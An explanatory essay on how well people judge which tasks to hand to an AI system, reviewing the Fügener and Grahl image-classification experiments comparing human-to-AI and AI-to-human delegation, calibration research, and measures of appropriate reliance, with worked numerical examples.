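# How well people judge when to delegate to AI

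## What good delegation requires

Delegating to AI means having an AI system do a task and using its result in place of one's own, as when someone lets an assistant program answer an email or lets a car steer itself. To delegate well, a person has to judge beforehand which of the two, person or machine, will get that particular task right. Computer scientists have mostly treated this as a design problem, asking when a system should hand a case to a person, and researchers in information systems have run experiments in which people and software divide up a task. Before this work began, psychologists had spent decades measuring how well people judge their own knowledge.

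Suppose a shop owner has to file receipts under the right tax headings, and bookkeeping software can do it too. Each receipt is an item, meaning one instance of the task. In human-to-AI delegation, the person decides which items the AI does. The owner can look at a receipt and let the software file it without seeing which heading it picks, and the software's answer then counts as the owner's. In AI-to-human delegation, which some papers call inversion, deferral or routing, the software divides the items. It files the receipts on which its confidence score is high and leaves the rest for the owner.

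Advice differs from delegation because the owner sees the software's proposal, such as "travel", and then accepts or overrules it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) draw the same distinction in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, separating delegation, where only one party produces the final judgement, from arrangements that combine two judgements. An owner who gets advice can notice when an answer is absurd, but one who is deciding whether to delegate has to rely on what they can tell before any answer exists.

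### The rule

If the owner has probability *h* of filing a given receipt correctly and the software has probability *a*, moving that receipt to the software changes the expected number of correct receipts by *a* − *h*. So the owner should delegate when *a* exceeds *h*. If a mistake by the software is worse than a mistake by the owner, say λ times as bad, the owner should compare expected harm instead and delegate when λ(1 − *a*) is smaller than 1 − *h*.

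The rule compares the two parties on one item, and their overall records can point the other way. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, made this point with photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for damage from diabetes. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%, which looks like a case for letting the algorithm read everything. Giving it only part of the images brought the error down further, to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors at all on roughly 40% of the images and did much worse than its average on a small group. (Some of the gain had another origin: doctors relieved of the easy images could give several opinions on the rest.)

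### When the owner knows only an average

The owner seldom knows *a* for a particular receipt. People usually have a single overall figure, for instance that the software files 70% of receipts correctly. Using that figure in place of *a* gives a cruder rule, under which the owner delegates when their own estimated chance of filing the receipt correctly is below 70%. Similarly, the software can pass a receipt to the owner when its estimated chance of filing it correctly is below the owner's average accuracy.

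In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) say that people should do a task themselves if they are certain of the answer and delegate it if they are uncertain. They add that delegating an item one would definitely get wrong cannot make the result worse, however poor the other party is.

An owner can safely use the software's average accuracy in place of its accuracy on each item only if the owner's estimate of their own accuracy doesn't help predict the software's. Suppose that of 100 receipts, 50 are handwritten and 50 are printed. The owner gets 60% of the handwritten ones and 80% of the printed ones right, while the software gets 50% and 90% right, so each averages 70%. An owner who compares their accuracy on each type with the software's 70% average hands over the handwritten receipts and keeps the printed ones. This gives 25 + 40 = 65 correct,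 fewer than the 70 either would get alone. Comparing both accuracies item by item leads the owner to keep the handwritten receipts and hand over the printed ones, which gives 30 + 45 = 75 correct.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) bases its model of delegation on this problem. People cannot see everything relevant to an item, so they treat items that look the same to them as one category. The best they can do is to delegate a category when the machine's expected loss across it is lower than their own. Within a delegated category, they will still hand over some items they should have kept. The model also makes the strong assumption that people know which party does better in each category, perhaps from experience or from other users.

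At the other extreme is someone who knows only the two overall accuracies. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues that rules that use only this information generally cannot beat both parties. In delegation, this is because nothing the person knows varies from receipt to receipt, so they should send every receipt to the better party, which gives them that party's own score. The cruder rule above also uses a fixed average for the AI, but it can sort receipts by the owner's estimate of their own chances.

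### Ten receipts

How much that estimate is worth shows up in a small example. Of ten receipts the owner would file 6 correctly and the software 7, and at least one of them would get 9. Those totals fix the rest:

| Who gets the receipt right | Number of receipts |
|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| Only the owner | 2 |
| Only the software | 3 |
| Neither | 1 |

The owner and the software are complementary, meaning that they make mistakes on different receipts. The best possible division gives each receipt to a party that gets it right, whenever there is one, and gets 9 right in total. If the software had been right on the owner's 6 and just one more, no division could have got more than 7 right.

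An owner who knows exactly which four receipts they would get wrong delegates those four. The software gets three of them right, for a total of 6 + 3 = 9. Software can delegate equally well if its confidence score is low on the three receipts it would get wrong and high on the others. It hands those three to the owner, who gets two right, for a total of 7 + 2 = 9. Neither method requires any information about the other party.

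Now suppose the owner picks four receipts at random to delegate. The owner can expect to get 3.6 of the six remaining receipts right, and the software 2.8 of the four delegated ones, for a total of 6.4. If the software handled all ten, the expected total would be 7. If two of the four delegated receipts are ones the owner would have missed, the expected total is 6.8, which is still below 7. If three are, it is 7.8. So the owner has to spot more than half of their own mistakes before choosing which receipts to delegate works better than delegating all of them.

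An owner who knew they couldn't tell which receipts they would miss would put their chance at 60% on each, see that this is below the AI's 70%, and delegate all ten for a score of 7. The random delegator scores 6.4 because they keep six receipts, believing they can tell. Not knowing one's weak spots lowers the score by two from a possible nine, and false confidence about them lowers it by another 0.6.

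In real work, each party's chance of being right lies between 0 and 1, and then 9 out of 10 is an upper limit that even perfect use of the rule may not reach. If each party has an independent 70% chance of getting a receipt right, at least one of them will be right 91% of the time, but whoever must choose between them beforehand will still be right only 70% of the time.

Both directions of delegation can in principle reach the same total, as Fügener and colleagues also note, so any gap in practice must have another cause. One party may judge its own ability better, have better information about the item or the other party, or be unwilling to delegate. Software follows its designer's rule, whereas a person may dislike giving up control or may distrust a machine after seeing it fail. Fügener and colleagues found such a gap when people and an AI classified images, with a clear gain only when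 the AI delegated.

### Calibration and discrimination

Knowing which items one can and cannot get right goes by the name of metaknowledge. It has two components, and delegation needs both.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a person as calibrated if, over the long run, 70% of the statements they call 70% likely turn out to be true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Discrimination, which psychologists also call sensitivity or resolution, is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who correctly expects to get 75% of a memory test right but is mistaken about which answers those are. Their overall estimate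 is perfect, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

The ten receipts show how much each component contributes. Each of the four owners below would get 6 right working alone and delegates whenever their confidence is below the software's 70%.

| The owner's confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Receipts delegated | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every receipt | Good | None | 10 | 7 |
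| 100% on six, 0% on four, unrelated to which they get right | Good on average only | None | 4 | 6.4 |
| 95% on the six they get right, 80% on the four they miss | Poor (too high) | Perfect | 0 | 6 |
| 100% on the six they get right, 0% on the four they miss | Perfect | Perfect | 4 | 9 |

The owner who is 60% sure of everything is perfectly calibrated but gains nothing over the software. The owner whose confidence runs from 80% to 95% has the knowledge needed to delegate well, but expresses it on the wrong scale. Telling this owner to hand over anything below 90% would fix the problem. No cut-off would help the first two owners, because their confidence doesn't separate good receipts from bad. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix, provided someone notices it.

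Real people fall in between. A common measure of discrimination compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person and records how often the person was more confident in the right one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who had worked without AI averaged 0.75. The same group underestimated their scores by nearly one question on a six-question test. The 0.75 is rough because the test was very short and the figure includes only the 82 people who had at least one right and one wrong answer, but it puts ordinary discrimination well above chance and well below that of the last owner in the table.

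Discrimination also changes with the task. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) point out that the same person will seem to have more of it on an easy task than on a hard one, and none when performing at chance. Someone who answers two-choice questions at chance is right half the time by luck and can't tell the lucky answers from the errors. Similarly, someone who finds all their receipts equally baffling can't judge which ones to delegate, so they should delegate them all. To do so, they must notice that the receipts baffle them, which is a matter of calibration.

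### Hard questions and easy ones

By the 1970s, psychologists had found that people only partly recognize when they are likely to be wrong. People are overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared results from 16 of their own experiments and sub-experiments with two-answer questions. The share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lowered their confidence when questions got harder, but not by nearly enough. Psychology graduate students were no better calibrated on questions about psychology than on general knowledge, once the two sets were equally difficult. Weather forecasters, who had given probabilities for years, were well calibrated.

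Because of this pattern, people keep hard items that they should hand over, and they delegate easy ones that they would have got right. In typical figures from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), answers that people call 70% likely are right about 60% of the time, those they call 90% likely about 75%, and those they call certain about 80%. Interpolating between the first two figures suggests that someone with this profile, using software that is right 70% of the time, should keep an item only when they feel at least about 83% sure. If they keep everything above 70%, as the rule seems to require, they will keep some items that the software is more likely to get right.

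Researchers dispute how much of the hard-easy effect is a real bias. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of it comes from how researchers measure it. On a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, someone who gets everything right can only err towards too little confidence, and someone at chance only towards too much, so any noise in the ratings produces the effect. Overconfidence is also usually scored as confidence minus accuracy, so an unlucky run of answers automatically raises the score. In data from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for both problems, it fell by about 2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

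They also found that overconfidence varies with how the questions are chosen. Across 95 sets of questions that researchers had put together in the usual way, average confidence was 73% and accuracy was 64%. Across 35 sets drawn at random from a natural population, such as all the countries of the world, confidence was also 73% but accuracy was 72%. Difficulty explains part of that gap, but among hard sets with the same accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was still 10 points on the hand-picked questions and 5 on the random ones. People often choose questions for a quiz or test set because they are tricky, while everyday work, such as processing a shop's receipts, isn't selected that way. An experiment on delegation that uses hand-picked questions can therefore make people look worse at judging themselves than they are in their own work.

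## The experiment that compared the two directions of delegation

Between 2018 and 2021, three researchers at the University of Cologne and one at the University of Minnesota ran the experiments that revealed that gap. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) first reported the work. A later working paper added two experiments from 2021, and *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reported the work in the journal *Information Systems Research*. The two working papers give the same accuracies for the experiments they share, and the journal article's abstract states the same conclusions without the figures.

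The researchers set out three conditions under which delegation can beat the better party working alone. The person and the AI must have complementary strengths. Whoever delegates must recognize which items the other party would do better, which the researchers think depends most on judging one's own ability well. They must also have a workable rule for delegating and follow it.

They expect the first condition to hold wherever people can do something without being able to explain how, which economists call Polanyi's paradox. Nobody can write down the rules by which they recognize a dog, so programmers can't copy those rules into software, and a neural network has to learn its own from examples. Because the rules differ, people and the network should make mistakes on different images. Software easily meets the third condition, so the experiments mostly test whether people can tell which items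 to hand over and whether they are willing to do it.

### One hundred photographs

The task was to say what a photograph shows. The researchers took 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labeled images used to train and test image software. Next to each photograph they showed ten possible answers, each with its name and 13 example pictures. Only one answer was right. For a photograph of a poodle, the wrong answers included German shepherds, boxers and huskies.

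The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, a neural network trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It gives every class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. That score can serve as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The network classified 77 of the 100 photographs correctly.

In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants received 50 cents, another 5 cents for each image they got right, and a dollar more if they could afterwards estimate that number to within five. The job took just under an hour and paid $4.45 on average.

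One group of 149 classified all the images themselves. A second group of 154 saw the same screens with an extra button, "Delegate this question to the AI", at a random place among the answers. The researchers told this group at the start how accurate the AI was. Anyone who pressed the button didn't see the AI's answer, but it counted as their own and they earned the 5 cents if it was right. The researchers didn't tell either group during the task which answers were right, because earlier work had found that people can lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

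The remaining 146 people stood in for the workers an AI would delegate to. They did the same task as the first group, on all 100 images. The researchers later worked out what would have happened if the AI had divided the work.

The researchers set the cut-off for the AI's rule at 0.717, the first group's average accuracy. If the AI's highest score for an image was at least 0.717, they kept the AI's answer. Otherwise, they used the answer that a particular member of the third group had given. For instance, a top score of 0.60 means that the AI has an estimated 60% chance of being right. An average person does better than that, so the image goes to the person. Applying the rule to all 100 images gave one result for that person and the AI as a pair, and the researchers repeated this for each of the 146 people.

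| Arrangement | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% | 13.2 points |
| People delegating to the AI | 154 | 74.0% | 10.1 points |
| AI alone | – | 77.0% | – |
| AI delegating to people | 146 | 87.0% | 4.2 points |
| Best possible division | – | 89.9% | – |

People who could delegate scored 2.4 points higher than people who couldn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .12), and they still scored below the AI. Scores were 13 points higher when the AI delegated than when people did. Only 3 of the 146 pairs scored lower than the AI alone, so delegating helped even when the worker was much worse than the AI. The choice of cut-off mattered little, since any value between 0.65 and 0.81 gave an average above 84%.

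### Where the mistakes went

The 2019 version reports that the AI was right on 98.6% of the images it kept, while people were right on only 74.9% of the images they kept.

The AI was 98.6% accurate on the images it kept, or about one mistake in 70. Out of every 100 images, it must therefore have handed people 22 of the 23 it would have got wrong and about 7 it would have got right. People got about 17 of those 29 right, ten more than the AI would have, which accounts for the whole rise from 77 to 87. Judging by a similar group in the next experiment, people who delegated handed the AI about 13 images in 100. They were 74.9% accurate on the other 87, so they got about 22 of those wrong.

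The researchers sorted the images by how many members of the first group had got each one right. Among the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of that group had got right, people delegated the harder ones more often. The fitted delegation rate rose from about 2% for images everyone in the first group had got right to about 18% for images 70% had got right. Among the 41 harder images, the fitted rate stayed at about 18%, whether a third of the first group had missed an image or nearly everyone had.

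### Teaching people the AI's rule

The second experiment was designed to distinguish between several possible explanations for that pattern. People might not have known which images they were getting wrong. They might have known, but never thought of a sensible rule for using the button. Or they might have preferred not to hand work to a machine.

The researchers recruited another 453 people and asked them to rate their certainty about each image from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). A baseline group could choose which images to delegate and got no further help. A second group had the same choice but was advised to copy the AI's rule by delegating every image they rated 1, 2 or 3 and classifying the rest themselves. The third group couldn't choose, and any image they rated below 4 went to the AI automatically.

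| Condition | People | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy | Images delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 150 | 74.8% | 77% | 13.1% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 76.7% | 80% | 34.2% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 77.5% | 79% | 33.5% |

Delegation rose two and a half times, but accuracy barely changed. Enforcing the rule raised mean accuracy by 2.7 points over the baseline, which was just statistically significant (p = .048), while explaining it led to a 1.9-point increase that wasn't significant (p = .21). Neither group's mean differed detectably from the AI's 77%.

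People's median scores were higher than their mean scores. At least half of those who had the rule explained scored 80% or more, which is better than the AI, but a few very low scores, down to 24%, pulled the group's average back to the AI's level. So people can gain by delegating when they have a good rule, though the typical participant with one beat the AI by only about three images, far fewer than the ten the AI gained by delegating to people.

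The certainty ratings followed the same pattern as the delegation rates. On the easier images, average certainty rose from about 2.8 to 3.9 as the share of people who could classify the image rose from 70% to 100%. On the harder ones, it stayed around 2.8 whether 20% or 60% of people could classify the image. The researchers conclude that people can judge their ability on easy images but not on hard ones. In their account, people delegated sensibly based on which images they thought were difficult, but they were wrong about which ones were.

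A flat line across images doesn't mean that individuals had no idea, though. It averages over everyone who saw an image, and a dog owner may be rightly sure of a breed that baffles most people. The accuracy at each level of certainty gives a better view of what individuals knew. In the baseline group, for the images that people kept, it was as follows:

| Certainty rating | Share of kept images classified correctly |
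|---|---|
| 1 (uncertain) | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 (certain) | 87% |

People who couldn't tell when they were likely to be right would have been equally accurate at every confidence rating. The participants were twice as accurate when certain as when uncertain, although some of this difference must come from easy images that almost everyone got right and felt sure about. But they were still wrong on 13% of the images they rated 4, the top rating, and these images made up about two thirds of the total. The AI kept a similar share of the images and got 1.4% of them wrong.

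### How much of the gap is self-knowledge

Images that are hard for people may also be hard for the AI. If so, even someone who identifies those images perfectly would gain little by delegating them. The published figures allow a rough check of this.

Images that people got wrong tended to be harder for the AI too. At least one of them was right on 89.9% of the images, compared with the 93.5% expected if their mistakes had been independent. It follows from the three accuracies that the AI was right on about 64% of the images that a typical person missed and about 82% of those that the person got right.

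This undermines the rule that the researchers taught, which was to delegate at certainty 3 because people were right 68% of the time at that level and the AI was right 77% of the time. But 77% is the AI's average over all the images. It probably did worse on the ones that made people hesitate, so delegating some of those may have gained nothing. In the first experiment, people's total score (74.0%) was lower than their score on the images they kept (74.9%), so the AI must have scored below 74% on the images they delegated. If they delegated 13% of the images, the AI got about 68% of those right.

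Shared difficulty also hurts the AI's delegation. When the AI delegated, people missed about 12 of the 29 images they received. When people delegated under the enforced rule, the AI missed about 14 of the 34 images it received. The two directions therefore led to about the same number of mistakes on delegated images. They differed mainly in the number of mistakes on images the delegator kept, about 9 for people and 1 for the AI, as the researchers' explanation predicts. The 9 is an estimate that assumes people got 87% of the roughly 66 images they kept right, as the baseline group did at certainty 4. It is probably low, because some people in the enforced-rule group seem to have overstated their certainty.

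### Were people reluctant?

Fügener and colleagues say their participants showed no aversion to the AI, since they most often delegated the images they were least certain about, and delegation more than doubled once people had a rule. The journal article's abstract keeps this claim, contrasting poor metaknowledge, which people are unaware of, with a conscious reluctance to use AI.

Some of the experiment's results don't fit well with the explanation that people delegate poorly because they lack self-knowledge. People in the baseline group kept images that they rated 1, the lowest certainty, and got fewer than half of them right, although they knew that the AI got 77% right on average. They had the self-knowledge they needed and didn't act on it. Perhaps they hadn't thought of delegating the images they were unsure about, or perhaps they wanted to do the work themselves. In the group with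 the enforced rule, where people could keep an image only by rating their certainty 4, average certainty on the hard images was about 3.2, against 2.8 in the baseline group. The researchers suggest that some people reported a 4 to stop the image from going to the AI.

The experiments on feedback raise the same doubt more sharply. The researchers ran two, several years apart, and the earlier one appears only in the 2019 version. In that experiment, 604 people classified 50 images and then another 50. Half of them learned after each of the first 50 whether they had been right, and half could delegate during the second 50. Feedback changed neither accuracy nor the amount of delegation, which was about 20% with or without it. Being able to delegate raised accuracy from 71% to 76–77%, roughly the AI's level. This gain of about 5 points was clearly significant, unlike the 2.4-point gain in the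 first experiment. The later version leaves this experiment out, so its readers get a somewhat bleaker picture of human delegation than the researchers' data as a whole support.

The replacement, which the later working paper calls Study 3, ran in February 2021 with 289 people. One group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the right answer after every image, while the other got no feedback. Feedback again made no detectable difference. Accuracy was 53.4% without it and 54.4% with it, and both groups delegated about 12% of the images.

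These participants were far less accurate than the 2018 participants, while the AI was as accurate as before. Anyone who delegated every image would have scored 77% and earned about $1.20 more than the average participant, with much less effort. They needed to know only that the AI was better overall, not which images were hard. Yet half of the participants in each group delegated at most one of the 100 images. Those who got feedback could see during the task that the AI was outscoring them.

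There are at least three possible explanations for so little delegation. The researchers blame the pandemic, citing other evidence that Mechanical Turk workers became more careless, and they avoid comparing the 2021 scores directly with the earlier ones. But carelessness explains the low accuracy better than the low delegation, since someone clicking at random among the ten answers and the button would have delegated about 9% of the images. People may also have been overconfident, since their average certainty was above 3 out of 4 even on the hard images. That would be a failure of metaknowledge too, but one of calibration, whereas the researchers' main argument is about discrimination. Finally, people may have preferred to do the task themselves. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it is hard to call it evidence that people were willing to delegate.

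Reluctance can explain why people without help delegated so little, but it can't explain why they gained so little from delegating more. When the enforced rule took the decision away from them, they handed over a third of the images and still ended up 9.5 points below what the AI achieved as the delegator.

### The AI's side of the comparison

The AI delegated well because its scores were calibrated on average, with a mean top score of 0.769 against 77 correct answers, and separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the cut-off. In *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a summary for general readers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the four researchers wrote that the AI "knows precisely what it does not know". The longer summary of the journal article by Fügener and colleagues extends this claim to modern AI in general.

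The evidence for that comes from one network and 100 photographs of the kind it was trained on. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024), a paper on drug discovery, notes in discussing the study that standard neural networks have no built-in way to estimate their certainty, and that careless use can lead to overconfident predictions. Like the people in the experiment, a network that assigned high certainty to its wrong answers would fail to delegate those photographs.

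The researchers' fourth experiment partly answers this objection. In January 2021 they lowered the resolution of all the photographs, which made them harder than the images on which the network had trained. The network's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. The 150 people who classified alone got 48.1% right, and the 148 who could delegate got 51.2%, handing over only 7.6% of the images. The researchers then applied the AI's rule to the first group's answers, trying cut-offs from 0 to 1. Nearly any cut-off below 0.95 gave higher accuracy than either the AI or people alone. The best was 0.50, which gave about 63%, 9 points more than the AI alone and 15 more than people alone. The researchers identified it from the results, but this hardly matters because the original rule would have used people's average of 0.48, which is very close.

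So the AI's scores were still useful after it had become much less accurate. But blur is a fairly mild change, because the photographs still showed things from the 1,000 classes the network had learned. A picture of something outside those classes would be a harder test. The network has to pick one of its classes for every picture, and the experiments don't show whether its score would be low when no class fits.

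People also had an advantage on the images that the AI passed on, because they chose among ten answers, one of which was always right, while the network appears to have chosen among all 1,000 classes. The 2019 version reports that the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring ones for 94 of the 100 images, including 17 of the 23 it got wrong. With the same ten options, the network might have ruled out its first choice and got some of those 17 right, which would have raised its score when working alone and left people fewer mistakes to correct. How many it would have got right depends on how many of its wrong answers were among the ten options, which the researchers don't report.

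The AI never handed anyone an image. The people in the third group classified all 100 photographs without knowing that the researchers would use only some of their answers. A worker who received only the 29 difficult ones could get tired or discouraged, or could do better with more time for each. The researchers favour the hopeful version, in which the AI takes the dull images and leaves people the interesting ones, but they note that people would lose control over their work. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) observe that such simulations don't show how people perform when an AI actually delegates to them. They have since had an AI delegate to people, and later studies have done the same, including *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used a language model.

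Having the AI delegate also saves people work, which the accuracy figures don't measure. People need to look at only about 29 images, instead of the full 100 they have to look at when they decide which ones to hand over.

### How far the result has held up

The researchers acknowledge that Mechanical Turk workers may be careless or may have learned to game experiments, so they admitted only workers who had at least 90% positive reviews and passed a test, and they excluded anyone who had taken part in their earlier studies. They make no claim about absolute numbers, such as the share of tasks that people in general would delegate, and they say that specialized work could strengthen or weaken the effects.

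The experiments reuse the same 100 photographs. The significance tests show that another group of workers would probably give similar results on these photographs, but not that the results would hold for other photographs. The repeated finding that delegation is unrelated to difficulty on hard images comes from the same 41 images each time.

Within those limits, the basic findings recur. The baseline groups of 2018 and 2021 show the same flat line on hard images, and in none of the experiments did people who delegated do clearly better on average than the AI. The closest repetitions come from the same research group. In *Exploring User Heterogeneity in Human Delegation Behavior towards AI*, Fuegener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) moved the task from the web to a laboratory, again with 100 images, and let people delegate during the last 50. They found four types of delegator, who differed in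 how much they delegated, how well they judged themselves and how well they did overall. An average delegation rate such as 13% therefore describes few people. In the 2018 baseline group, a quarter of the participants delegated one image or none, and another quarter delegated 20 or more.

*Enhancing AI Use*, a larger follow-up by Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, revises the claim about reluctance. It shares three of its four authors with the 2022 article. The study collected 56,000 delegation decisions on images and varied what people learned about the AI. People who received no extra information delegated about 19.5% of the images. The paper says that people often delegate too rarely as well as delegating the wrong tasks, and refers to "unwarranted algorithm aversion". Its appendix reports that people delegated less if they agreed more strongly with statements such as "I like to be in control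 over the things happening around me", and more if they trusted the AI more. These are correlations from a questionnaire, but they suggest that willingness to delegate varies from person to person and affects how much people hand over.

Evidence from outside image classification also supports the metaknowledge account. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) tested 149 German estate agents who predicted apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Participants who first saw an explanation of how the AI generally makes its predictions judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively, as expected if poor self-knowledge holds human delegation back. The gain appeared mainly when the explanation showed people that the AI reasoned differently from them, which lowered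 their overconfidence. The participants were doing work close to their own jobs, so poor self-assessment can't be explained by the use of Mechanical Turk workers or unusual dog photographs.

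## Measuring whether a delegation decision was good

In the Cologne experiments, people who could delegate got 74% of the images right. That figure depends on how well people recognize dogs, how good the network is and how sensibly people divided the images, so on its own it can't show whether anyone delegated well. For example, someone who delegates carefully to a weak network can score lower than someone who delegates carelessly to a strong one.

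How much a person's score improves over working alone is a weak measure of how well they delegate. Suppose someone gets 60% of items right and the software gets 80%. If they toss a coin to decide whether to delegate each item, they can expect to score 70%, a gain of 10 points that took no judgement. Delegating everything would have given them 80%, so only a score above what the better of the two would get alone is evidence that they chose the right items to delegate.

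In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" for cases where a person working with an AI outperforms the person alone, and "synergy" for cases where the combination outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. They accept that augmentation can be the right thing to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the work to an AI. For example, a hospital that may not let software read scans unattended mainly wants to know whether doctors do better with it. Unless there is synergy, anyone who is free to choose would do at least as well using either the person or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

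### Two shares

Take 100 items, divided as follows:

| Who gets the item right | Items |
|---|---|
| Both | 50 |
| Only the person | 15 |
| Only the AI | 25 |
| Neither | 10 |

Of 100 items, the person alone gets 65 right, the AI alone gets 75, and the best possible division between them gets 90. It makes no difference who does the 60 items that both or neither would get right, so only the 40 that exactly one of them would get right test the delegator's judgement.

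Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures for these 40 items. Relative AI reliance is how often people use the AI's answer when only the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when only they are right. Someone who uses the AI's answer on 15 of the 25 items only the AI gets right, and keeps their own on 9 of the 15 only they get right, scores 0.6 on both. With the 50 items both get right, their total is 74, nine more than the person alone and one fewer than the AI alone. Of the 16 items they lose, ten are underreliance, where they should have used the AI's answer, and six are overreliance, where they should have kept their own.

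Whether 0.6 is good depends on the other share. Someone who can't tell the items apart and uses the AI on 90% of them will score about 0.9 on AI reliance and 0.1 on self-reliance. If they use it on 30%, they will score about 0.3 and 0.7. The two shares add up to about 1 however often such a person uses the AI, so a sum above 1 is a sign that someone can tell the items apart to some degree.

| What the person does on the 40 items | AI reliance | Self-reliance | Total right out of 100 |
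|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0 | 1 | 65 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Uses the AI on 15 of 25, themselves on 9 of 15 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 74 |
| Always uses the AI | 1 | 0 | 75 |
| Uses the AI on 23 of 25, themselves on 3 of 15 | 0.92 | 0.2 | 76 |
| Always picks the right party | 1 | 1 | 90 |

The person who scores 76 beats the AI, even though their two shares add up to only 1.12, compared with 1.2 for the person who scores 74. They rely more on the AI, which is the stronger of the two. Raising the AI reliance share by 0.1 adds 2.5 items to the score, while raising the self-reliance share by 0.1 adds only 1.5. The total score therefore depends on how many items of each kind there are, as well as on the shares.

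To calculate the shares, researchers need to know what the person would have answered alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, and leave out items on which the first answer and the advice agree. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether someone whose final answer matches good advice had changed their mind because of it. This method suits advice better than delegation, because a person who delegates an item never answers it. Researchers then have to get the person's own answer at another time, or estimate it from how other people did, as Fügener and colleagues did with their images.

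Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The software was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the software's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. AI reliance was 30% without highlights and 39% with them (p = .05), while self-reliance hardly changed (72% without, 69% with).

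Without highlights, the two shares add up to 1.01, as one would expect if people kept their own answer about 70% of the time whether the advice was good or bad. This suggests that people could not recognize wrong advice, although the researchers take the 72% to mean that they could. With highlights, the sum is slightly better, at 1.08. The accuracy figures fit this reading. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% with unhighlighted advice and rose from 53.9% to 56.3% with highlighted advice, and the researchers found no significant gain over people alone.

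Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, not just by what they reported feeling. The studies defined the term in three different ways, and 20 of the 22 tested novices, so their results are difficult to compare.

### Decisions that were right but turned out badly

The two shares judge each decision by its result. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and contrasts it with strategy-graded reliance, which judges a decision by the results one could expect when making it. If a person has a 60% chance of getting an item right and the AI has a 90% chance, delegating the item is correct by the strategy-graded standard even if the AI then gets it wrong.

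The problem persists over many items. Suppose all 100 items are like that one, and the AI's and the person's mistakes are independent. Only the AI will be right on about 36 of them, and only the person on about 6. The best policy is to delegate all 100, and someone who does so scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. A researcher who looked only at the self-reliance score would conclude that this person gives in to every wrong answer the AI produces.

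Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid the problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker knows each party's chance of being right, given everything visible about the item and both answers, and always picks the answer with the higher chance. Guo and colleagues call the ideal decision-maker's expected score the rational benchmark, and the score of the better party alone the rational baseline. The difference between the two is the most that good judgement could add.

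They then look at how often the real person goes with the AI when the two answers differ, and ask what the best score would be for someone who did so exactly as often but always on the most suitable items. This splits the person's shortfall into two parts:

- Reliance loss is the benchmark minus that best score. It is the cost of using the AI too much or too little.
- Discrimination loss is that best score minus the person's actual score. It is the cost of using the AI on the wrong items.

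If each item in the 100-item example has two possible answers, the person and the AI disagree on 40. If the available information is also enough to show who is right, the benchmark is 90, and the ideal decision-maker uses the AI on 25 of those 40 items. The person who scored 74 used it on 21 (15 rightly and 6 wrongly). Someone who used it on 21 items where only the AI was right would have scored 50 + 21 + 15 = 86. So this person lost 4 points by using the AI too little and 12 by failing to tell when it was right. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 15 points between baseline and benchmark, which gives 0.27 and 0.8.

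| What the person does | Score | Best score at that level of AI use | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the AI on 15 of 25, themselves on 9 of 15 | 74 | 86 | 4 | 12 |
| Uses the AI on 23 of 25, themselves on 3 of 15 | 76 | 80 | 10 | 4 |
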